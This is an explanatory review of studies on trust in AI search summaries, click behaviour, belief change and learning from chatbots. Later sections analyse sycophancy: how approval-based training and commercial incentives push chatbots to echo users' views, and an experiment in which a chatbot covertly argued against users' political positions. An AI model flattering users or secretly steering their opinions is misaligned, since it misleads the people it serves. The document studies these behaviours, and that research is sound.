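Li and Aral conclude that showing a system's confidence lowers trust, whether that confidence is high or low. Their experiment doesn't establish this for high confidence, because no group saw only green, the colour that marked it. If answers with both green and orange were about as common as answers with only orange, the averages imply that people trusted the two-colour answers roughly as much as plain AI answers, and that the orange-only answers accounted for nearly all the loss of trust. That loss wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Li and Aral had put orange on claims that conflicted with other evidence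 online.

Participants also saw what percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful, which was either high (65% to 95%) or low (5% to 35%). Compared with high approval, low approval reduced trust by 0.21 points and willingness to share by 0.29. The average effect in the table is close to zero because the effects of high and low figures cancelled out. Li and Aral drew the percentages at random, so the figures carried no information about the answers, but participants had no way of knowing this.

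People with college degrees, people who worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more than others did. Links raised trust more among people without degrees and people who worked outside technology. Li and Aral conclude that links also sway people with less experience of AI more, but in their results the effect of links did not differ significantly by how often people used AI. They found no clear pattern by age, gender or ethnicity.

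Political differences in trust depended on the measure. In the experiment, Republicans rated the AI answers as more trustworthy than Democrats did, but in Pew's 2025 survey, nearly equal shares of the two parties (54% and 53%) had at least some trust in AI summaries. One possible reason is that the experiment covered nine mostly political subjects, while Pew asked about summaries in general. Subject did affect trust within the experiment, where every group trusted the answer on climate change most and the one on gun control least.

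Li and Aral also report that people who trusted an AI answer more spent less time on it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.1 fewer seconds on a page where people typically spent around 50 seconds. Trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time, so a person's trust rating is almost no help in predicting how carefully they read.

### What people do after seeing a summary

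Browsing records don't rely on people's own accounts of what they did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 US adults who let an app record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

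Pew's 1% and the 17% who told YouGov that they check a summary's sources can both be accurate, because Pew counted visits and YouGov counted people. If 17% of users each opened a source on one visit in 17, the overall rate would be 1%, and all of them could truthfully say that they check sources, even though they rarely did.

Pew's method makes the exact percentages uncertain. The app recorded the addresses of pages but not their contents, so Pew repeated all the searches in April to see which produced a summary. Google may have shown some users a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse, so Pew may have misclassified some searches. Pew also collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it could miss a click on a fourth. A session counted as finished when someone left the browser for five seconds, but that person could have been switching to a spreadsheet to use what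 they had just read.

A bigger difficulty is that, as Xu and colleagues also found, questions produce summaries far more often than short searches do. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website and will click through whether or not Google shows a summary. The difference between 8% and 15% could therefore come partly from the kind of search rather than the summaries.

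In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid AI Overviews from people chosen at random. They recruited 1,065 US users through Prolific, all with Chrome as their main browser and Google as their main search engine, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to the conversational AI Mode.

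| | AI Overviews visible | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved almost alike, which is good evidence that the AI Overviews caused the difference. The number of searches per person did not differ significantly between the groups, so additional searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

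The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when the extension hid them. For AI Overviews further down, clicks per search were 0.68 when they were shown and 0.69 when they were hidden. However, Google chooses the position, and it might put AI Overviews at the top only for questions that a short text can answer.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the share of searches with at least one outside click fell from 46% to 28%, a drop of 39%. Pew's records show a similar drop of 40%, from 15% to 9% of visits, counting clicks on both ordinary results and cited sources. Click rates were much higher in the experiment, probably in part because Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly and recruited active desktop users. Still, the similar drops suggest that AI summaries themselves caused much of the difference that Pew observed.

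### Satisfaction and stated trust

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5, both with and without AI Overviews. Over 95% of people in these two groups had not noticed any change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience.

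The survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small benefit. It asked about searching in general, and only about 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. Even if the Overviews saved people ten seconds on some of those searches, few would remember it two weeks later. The ratings also don't show whether people got correct answers.

The results for AI Mode are harder to interpret because many people assigned to it dropped out or bypassed the extension. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches for people using Google as usual. They also rated their experience much lower, between 2.9 and 3.2.

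People's stated intentions show the opposite pattern. In a study described in Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms*, 37% of people said they would click on at least one source in AI Mode, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. The two studies had different participants and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment had rated their trust in AI-generated information beforehand, so the data also allow a rare comparison of stated trust with behaviour. When AI Overviews were visible, people who rated their trust 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than less trusting people. When AI Overviews were hidden, the gap was only about 0.02. This is consistent with trusting people being more willing to stop at a summary, but the difference between the two gaps was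 not statistically significant.

AI Overviews reduced clicks by 0.19 per search even among less trusting people, and by 0.27 among more trusting people, so saying in a survey that they distrusted the summaries didn't keep people from stopping there. The difference was clearer for comfort with AI tools, with a reduction of 0.15 clicks among people who were less comfortable and 0.28 among those who were more comfortable.

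AI Overviews reduced clicks by 0.18 per search among participants aged 37 or younger and by 0.32 among older ones. This is somewhat surprising, because in surveys the oldest adults are the least likely to say they read the summaries. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since most of the older half of this sample was probably well under 65.

### What not clicking can mean

Without a summary, people usually open a page to find the answer, so the lost clicks can't all be counted as lost checks. The gardener who opens one page about vinegar and believes it hasn't checked anything either. If she reads only the summary, though, she loses the chance to notice who wrote the page, when they wrote it and what else they said, such as that most of the weeds grew back. Leaving without a click was also common before AI summaries, and in Pew's data, 85% of visits to search pages without a summary did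 not lead to a click on a result.

Whether to check depends on what a mistake would cost. If a check would reveal any error, it is worth making when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes the gardener two minutes, which she values at $1, and she puts the probability of error at 10%. A mistake about vinegar would waste $5, so the expected loss is 50 cents and she is right not to bother. A mistake about stopping a medicine might cost her the equivalent of $5,000. The expected loss is then $500, and she should certainly check.

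Now suppose she wrongly believes that AI answers about medicines fail only once in 10,000 times. The expected loss again seems to her to be 50 cents, and she leaves without clicking. In a browsing record, this search looks the same as the one about vinegar, but only the medicine search is overreliance, or would be if the answer turned out to be wrong. The record would also look the same if she had forgotten the name of a common weed, recognised it as soon as she read the summary and needed nothing more.

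The available evidence suggests that all of these happen, but it doesn't show how often. In the study that Press Gazette describes, some people stopped because they found the answer sufficient, while others stayed to ask the AI system follow-up questions. People who find an answer sufficient may still be wrong to trust it, since a wrong answer can seem complete. People say they verify answers on health and politics, which would be a sensible response to high stakes, but neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen have published click rates broken down by stakes.

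Browsing records can also miss checks, such as when someone looks in a book, asks a friend or uses another device. Some people use AI to do the checking. In a Reuters Institute survey across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news said they ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

Each explanation predicts something different, but to tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the summary said, whether it was correct and what the person believed afterwards.

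| Reason for not clicking | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| The summary met the need | People who don't click can answer their question correctly, and their confidence fits their accuracy |
| Little was at stake | People click much more when a mistake would be costly |
| Misplaced trust | People rarely click even when the summary is wrong and the matter is important, and they feel sure of the answer |

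Agarwal and Sen's extension already records the results page, scrolling and clicks. After a small random sample of searches, it could also briefly ask users what they now think the answer is, how sure they are and how much it matters. Fact-checkers could then grade the summaries those users saw. The questions would have to be infrequent, because people who expect them will read more carefully.

A purely random sample of searches would be inefficient because it would include few important errors. If 10% of summaries concerned something important and 9% of those were wrong, 1,000 summaries would include only nine such errors. Researchers would do better to sample medical and financial searches more heavily. They could also ask the same questions of people whose AI Overviews the extension had hidden, to see whether the extra clicks left them better informed.

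## What reading an AI answer does to beliefs

Many people read an AI summary and nothing else, so what they then believe depends largely on the summary. Researchers have proposed two accounts of how an answer becomes a belief. Both come from theoretical papers without experiments on users, but other teams have run experiments relevant to the accounts' predictions.

### Two accounts of the mechanism

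*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) builds on the concept of cognitive offloading, the use of one's body or surroundings to save mental effort, as when someone stores passwords on a computer instead of memorising them. In belief offloading, a person hands over part of the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. In a full case, the person holds the belief because of what the AI system wrote (uptake), acts on it (formation) and keeps relying on it later and in other situations (integration). The gardener meets all three conditions if an answer convinces her that vinegar works, she buys some, and a year later she still recommends it to her neighbours.

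Guingrich and colleagues therefore expect offloaded beliefs to last. They also expect these beliefs to affect a person's other beliefs, because they adopt a psychological model in which beliefs form a network and changing a central belief disturbs many others. If the gardener concludes from the vinegar answer that household products work as well as commercial ones, she may also change her mind about cleaning sprays and cold remedies.

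Belief offloading is hard to distinguish from ordinary trust in other people. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a human witness passes on a belief, while an AI system generates or frames a claim that the user would not have produced alone. But a doctor who gives a diagnosis also makes a claim that the patient would not have produced alone. Their definition of belief offloading does not depend on whether the belief is true or the source reliable, so offloading a belief is not in itself a sign of poor epistemic health.

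*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* defines "Epistemia" as a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. Because a chatbot searches, selects and explains in one reply, the user can have "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". If this is right, people should feel sure after reading a fluent answer whether or not it is correct, and more plausible wording should persuade them more even when the evidence is no better.

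Belief offloading would look much less important if the beliefs people took from AI faded within days. Epistemia would be a much weaker account if people's confidence closely followed the accuracy of the answers they read.

### One added paragraph on a results page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether an AI search summary changes what people think. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.) In April 2025, they showed each of 2,004 US adults one mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Participants could not click on the results, and the web addresses were fictitious so that familiar site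 names would not influence them.

Of the participants, 396 saw only the twelve results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the same results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The team reports that the summaries contained only information from the results.

Participants then rated the product or practice on three scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise). The team averaged these ratings into an attitude score. Participants also answered one question about their own future behaviour and one about policy. The table shows average scores from 1 to 6.

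| | No summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.05 |
| Intention | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.10 |
| Policy support | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.84 |

Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group without a summary to about the 60th percentile.

The effects on intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms moved both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effects of summaries of benefits were small and not statistically significant. Xu, Dash and colleagues still conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes, because they used a joint test that can give a significant result when only one kind of summary has an effect. The difference in strength between the two kinds of summary was not significant for any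 outcome, so the results don't show that summaries of harms persuade more than summaries of benefits.

Policy scores fell after participants read a summary of harms. They should have risen, because the team describes the questions as measuring support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. The fall fits the team's conclusion only if they reversed the scale before the analysis, which their description of the measure does not mention.

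Placing the summary at the top instead of in the middle affected only attitudes. At the top, a summary of harms lowered the attitude score by a further 0.26 points. A summary of benefits raised it by a further 0.15, which was not significant on its own. The team attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives.

Summaries of benefits also had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI in general. But participants gave these ratings after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced how familiar the topic seemed.

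The experiment shows the effect of adding a one-sided paragraph, and that effect may have little to do with AI. No group saw a paragraph by a human editor, which might have had as large an effect. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same text about equally whether it was presented as an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

Participants with a summary probably also gave the results less attention. The team found no significant difference in reading time among its five groups, but all four groups with a summary averaged longer (95 to 103 seconds) than the group without one (86). Together, the four groups averaged about 12 seconds longer, which would be significant. Reading 100 words usually takes about twice that, so unless people only skimmed the summary, they must have spent less time on the rest of the page.

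### Moving people and misleading them

An AI answer can change someone's mind without misleading them. A reader who thought raw milk was wholesome and became warier after reading about *E. coli* and *Salmonella* ended up with a better-founded belief. Another reader, whose view of raw milk improved by the same amount after a summary of its benefits, ended up with a worse-founded one. In their main analysis, Xu, Dash and colleagues combined the topics and asked whether things were good or bad, a question with no agreed correct answer. Their results therefore measure influence and can't be used to tell whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate.

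Still, the summaries misrepresented the balance of the page, and that can mislead even a careful reader. Suppose the gardener puts the odds that vinegar works at 1 to 4, or 20%. If she reads eight independent results, four that each double the odds and four that each halve them, she stays at 20%. If she reads only a summary of the four favourable results, she doubles her odds four times, to 16 to 4, or 80%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is assuming that the summary fairly represents what the system found.

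The researchers told GPT-4o to leave out one side, and participants had no reason to suspect this, although the opposing results were on the same page. The effect of a quarter of a standard deviation therefore comes from a completely one-sided summary. A summary that mentioned both benefits and harms would probably move people less.

How much attitudes change also seems to depend on how controversial the topic is. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, gave 483 people a page of search results with an AI overview and an AI-generated podcast on the same question. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion. They also changed more when people heard the podcast before seeing the search results. Because every results page included an AI overview, the experiment could not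 isolate the overview's effect.

### Detail, tone and the 21% who switched sides

If plausible wording takes the place of evaluation, as the Epistemia account holds, the way an answer is written should strongly affect what readers believe. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* with 304 US participants. Each person rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each, and then set the slider again. Participants could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to lean one way.

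The responses varied in detail and tone. Brief ones had one citation and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hesitant, neutral or emphatic, and the emphatic responses used wording such as "undoubtedly". In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, though participants did not know this. In the opinion task, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

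| Change after reading the AI response | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's opposing view | 21.0% |
| Already shared the AI's view and became surer | 28.7% |
| Kept an opposing view but became less sure | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's view | 19.3% |

The 21% figure combines the fact-checking and opinion tasks, and its denominator includes cases where the AI already agreed with the participant. The AI disagreed in about 37% of the fact-checking cases and half of the opinion cases, or 43% overall. Participants therefore adopted the AI's view in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them.

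Participants switched more readily in fact-checking, where every switch to the AI's side corrected a mistake and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The 21% is therefore not a measure of how often AI misleads people. In the opinion task, which had no correct answers, agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. These rates may be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and some of them had probably ignored correct advice.

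The most common change was that people became more confident in a view the AI shared. Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance ratios leave out this change. How much an AI's agreement should count as evidence is a separate problem, especially when the AI tends to agree with its users.

Detailed responses made people more likely to switch sides. A neutral tone moved people furthest towards the AI's view, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hesitant one. Emphatic responses were no better than hesitant ones at getting people to change sides. These results count against a simple version of Epistemia in which the most confident text is always the most persuasive.

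The effect of detail is harder to interpret. Two relevant citations are better evidence than one, so responding to them can be sensible, but a careless reader might be equally impressed by irrelevant ones. Because the AI was always right about the facts, the experiment could not distinguish sensible responses from careless ones. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones, a result much closer to what Epistemia predicts.

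Some participants moved away from the AI's view because they misunderstood it. They misidentified which side it was on in 9.8% of cases, and in three quarters of those they moved away from its actual view. When the team classified cases by what participants thought the AI's view was, the share of cases in which they moved away from it fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. An accurate answer can therefore leave a reader with a false belief, and auditing the answer's text would not reveal this.

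### Learning from a chatbot and from a search engine

People can also learn true things from an AI answer but understand them less well than if they had searched themselves. The marketing researchers Melumad and Yun found evidence of this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In the usual design, which Melumad describes in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, the researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, through either a chatbot or a Google search.

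Participants then wrote advice for a friend. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that chatbot users wrote less informative advice, even in tests that gave both groups identical facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing its source. They found the chatbot-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

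The tests with identical facts are especially useful because differences in the information supplied can't explain their results. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves. But the depth of written advice also depends on how much effort people put into writing it. The experiments compared the depth of people's advice, which can be shallow and still correct.

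In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) expected a similar disadvantage for chatbots but did not find one. Each of their 194 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to research one of four debated questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments on both sides and explained their own position.

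Chatbot users gave 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58. Chatbot users scored 2.82 and search users 2.85 on a critical reasoning scale from 0 to 4, which rewarded coherent explanations that mentioned several perspectives. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups were also about equally certain of their opinions, and about two thirds of each had not changed their attitude.

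A study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The reported margins of error are consistent with chatbot users being worse at critical reasoning by about 0.3 standard deviations, or better by nearly as much. GPT-5 mini also did most of the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to arguments it had supplied itself, although its scores closely matched a researcher's on samples of 20 responses.

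Chatbot users spent longer researching than search users, about eight minutes compared with five and a half, so they came up with fewer new arguments per minute (about 0.35 compared with 0.47). The chatbot may have been less efficient, or people may have found it more engaging. Either way, the extra time may have hidden a disadvantage that would have appeared if both groups had stopped after five minutes.

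| | Melumad and Yun | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learning about a topic, such as growing vegetables, in order to advise a friend | Exploring a long-running public debate |
| Measure | Depth and usefulness of written advice | New arguments and quality of a short explanation |
| Chatbot | ChatGPT or similar | GPT-5 mini |
| Participants | 10,462 across seven experiments | 194 |

The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. Most people have heard the main arguments about school uniforms, so neither tool can teach them much. Someone who has never grown vegetables has more to learn, and may learn more by comparing several gardeners' methods. infoDOCKET similarly limits the practical conclusion to knowledge of how to do things.

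The measures also differ in what they can detect. A list of arguments shows what people can repeat. Yu and colleagues asked for an explanation of only two to five sentences, which leaves little room to show deep understanding. Writing advice for a friend lets people show more of what they know, but also makes it easier to be lazy.

A better model is a less likely explanation for the difference. If chatbots harm learning by sparing people the work of combining sources, as the tests with identical facts suggest, a more accurate model would not solve the problem. But nobody can be sure, because the two teams' tasks, measures and models all differed. An experiment that gave users of an old model and users of a new one the same advice task would help separate these explanations.

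Studies of students are similarly mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users reported less mental effort than search users but explored the material in less depth. In another experiment, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but scored lower on a test than those who studied in traditional ways. By contrast, *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found that AI use was generally associated with better achievement and better higher-order reasoning. Its explanation is that results depend heavily on how teachers use the technology. Someone reading a search summary at home has no teacher to set exercises or ask follow-up questions.

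### Confidence, decisions and the range of searching

For decisions, it matters whether people notice when an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues on health questions. People who could use both search and a chatbot answered about as accurately as people with ordinary search. But they were often very confident even when wrong, particularly when they had used the chatbot. Epistemia predicts this pattern, though the finding comes from a qualitative study.

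An earlier comparison of ChatGPT and Google Search, which Yu and colleagues summarise, found that ChatGPT users finished their tasks faster and rated the information more highly. But ChatGPT performed poorly at fact-checking, which created a risk of overreliance. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so users will be misled less often, but they may not have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

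Chatbots may also affect what people look for. Wu and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which AI search intensified selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that supports one's existing views. The gardener who already likes vinegar, for example, may ask mainly about its advantages. Yu and colleagues instructed participants to list arguments on both sides, which may have prompted everyone to look for both and made such an effect harder to see in their experiment.

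In everyday browsing, however, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found patterns consistent with more individual exploration of the web among people who use language models (*Beyond Search*). Curious people may be more likely to adopt chatbots, so this doesn't show that chatbots broadened anyone's searching. People can also visit more websites while looking for only one side of an argument.

### How long the effects last

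Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. The experiment with mock results pages typically took participants four and a half minutes in total. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people set the slider again right after reading each response, with their first answer still marked on it. Yu and colleagues tested people immediately after they finished their research.

Effects on learning may fade. Wang and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues compared ordinary search with search that included a chat interface and found that chat improved immediate learning but not longer-term retention. A quiz taken straight afterwards would therefore have overstated the chat interface's lasting benefit.

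*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the longest experiment here. In it, 3,160 registered voters used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks to get used to it, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that followed hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

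The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about the same policy moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, measured immediately afterwards. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion grew over time.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to this version never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues still estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for who had received the intended arguments, so rarity does not explain everything. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

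This is reassuring about occasional remarks on subjects users did not ask about. It is weaker evidence about search answers, because someone who asks about raw milk is interested in the subject and reads a text devoted to it. A smaller test in the same project was closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later.

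Some of that influence clearly lasted for three weeks, as belief offloading would require, though the estimates are too imprecise to show how much of it faded. The researchers measured opinions about social media, so the result does not show whether people retained false beliefs. They also did not test whether the change spread to related opinions.

The project followed people for about three months, including the first four weeks. None of the other experiments lasted nearly as long, and *The calculator analogy* notes that studies of language models' long-term effects are still lacking. It is therefore still unknown whether months of reading AI answers make people's factual beliefs more or less accurate, or make people better at judging when to doubt those answers.

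## How agreement misleads even a rational user

Most of the experiments on AI answers gave people a text that took no account of what they already believed. In a conversation, people often reveal their view before the chatbot replies, and the reply may lean towards it. This can mislead even a user who reasons carefully, according to two theoretical studies from February 2026. In both, a user who applies Bayes' rule without error can become nearly certain of something false. In one of them, this can happen even when the chatbot states only facts.

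### Where the agreement comes from

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on human judgements, a step known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers at a time and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives every answer a score. Developers then adjust the language model so it produces high-scoring answers more often. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly.

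Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much this can change a chatbot's behaviour. In their idealised version of the training, every answer gets a weight that grows with its reward, and the chatbot's odds of endorsing a user's false claim change as follows:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times \frac{\text{average weight of agreeing answers}}{\text{average weight of correcting answers}}$$

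Training on user approval does the most damage where a model's answers were already mixed. Suppose that, before this training, a model endorses the claim that vinegar permanently clears a lawn of weeds in 20% of its answers to people who believe it. If training gives agreeing answers three times the weight of correcting ones, the odds of endorsement rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the model endorses the claim 43% of the time. If it had endorsed the claim only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise that to about three in 1,000.

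Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified objection. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the team generated several answers to each of those questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining questions, it became less common. Approval training can therefore make a chatbot more or less truthful, depending on the question. The 30–40% figure may not apply to the private reward models that AI companies use.

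Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when users rate the answers to their own questions, as they do when they click a thumbs-up button. OpenAI withdrew one sycophantic update and attributed the sycophancy partly to giving such short-term feedback too much weight.

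Approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. A chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to support it, or continue the text in a way that fits what the user has written. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, add a commercial explanation in which nobody rewards agreement. Suppose a company advertises how well its model does at mathematics, and a user with a tax question wonders whether it is equally good at tax. A model with precise information can give answers far from what the user expected, so bold answers look like a sign of quality. If the model is weaker on tax, the company has a reason to make it exaggerate, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

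The incentive changes if users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. Checks tend to expose a weak model, so answers close to the user's expectations become safer for the company. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users' rate of checking rises steeply enough with surprise, the company's best policy is to shift at least some answers towards what the user already believes. Their result concerns an idealised company and is not evidence about a real one, but it could help explain why sycophancy varies by subject. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models gave in to a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

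### True statements, biased selection

Cheng and Reshidi illustrate sycophancy with two imagined users who ask about intermittent fasting. One expects it to work, and the chatbot mentions studies that found clear benefits for weight. The other suspects it is a fad, and the chatbot mentions studies that found no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both replies can be true, since fasting may help people lose weight about as well as other diets do, but each user hears only the evidence that fits her initial view.

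As with omissions in a search summary, checking each sentence against its source would reveal nothing wrong with either reply. But while a one-sided summary of vinegar trials pushes all its readers the same way, a sycophantic chatbot's selection depends on the user and pushes each one further towards what they already believe. Two neighbours with opposing views who consult it could both become more confident and disagree more than before.

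### Surer, but no nearer the truth

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats the effect of agreement as a sampling problem. Its hypothetical user forms a guess from a little evidence and tells it to the chatbot. The chatbot gives her an example, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, whatever the user has guessed. As examples accumulate, she comes to favour the explanation that predicts them best, which will be the true one if she has considered it. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she gives them the same weight as examples from an unbiased chatbot.

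Suppose vinegar doesn't permanently clear weeds, but 100 gardeners each think there is a 20% chance that it does. Each guesses at random with those odds, so 20 guess that vinegar works and 80 that it doesn't. Three quarters of reports would be favourable if vinegar worked, but only one quarter if it didn't. The sycophantic chatbot gives each gardener a report drawn as if her guess were true.

| | Receive a favourable report | Receive an unfavourable report |
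|---|---|---|
| 20 who guess that vinegar works | 15 | 5 |
| 80 who guess that it doesn't | 20 | 60 |
| Belief that it works, after the report | 43% | 8% |

In total, 35 gardeners rise to 43% and 65 fall to 8%. The average belief is still exactly 20%, so the reports have brought the group no closer to the truth. With an unbiased chatbot, 25 gardeners would have received a favourable report and 75 an unfavourable one, and the average would have fallen to 16.5%. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result, that the average belief after the chatbot's example equals the average belief before it:

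$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Here *h* is any hypothesis, $d_0$ is the evidence the user started with and $d_1$ is the chatbot's example. The average covers all the guesses she might have stated and all the examples she might have received.

The average doesn't show how each person's belief changes. A gardener who guessed that vinegar works and keeps to that guess will receive about three favourable reports for every unfavourable one. After six favourable and two unfavourable reports, her odds that vinegar works have risen from 1:4 to 81:4, a probability of 95%. If the conversations go on long enough, about 20 of the 100 gardeners will be almost certain that vinegar works and about 80 almost certain that it doesn't. The share who favour the false claim will be the same as when they first guessed, but the gardeners will be more confident.

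Each gardener's only mistake is to believe that the examples came from the world rather than from her own guess. She doesn't engage in wishful thinking or ignore evidence she dislikes. The chatbot also made 80 gardeners surer of something true, so the harm sycophancy does in this model depends on how many people start with the wrong idea.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

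Many people begin with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it can't show that the guess is too narrow. A sequence such as 14, 2, 88 would show this at once. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. The table shows how many people found the rule and how much their confidence changed between the first and last rounds.

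| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them ended with the wrong rule. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule, and they lost most of their confidence. Losing confidence was the right response for the 70% of them who hadn't found it. But each rating refers to the person's current guess, so a change in confidence can reflect a switch to a new guess as well as doubts about an old one.

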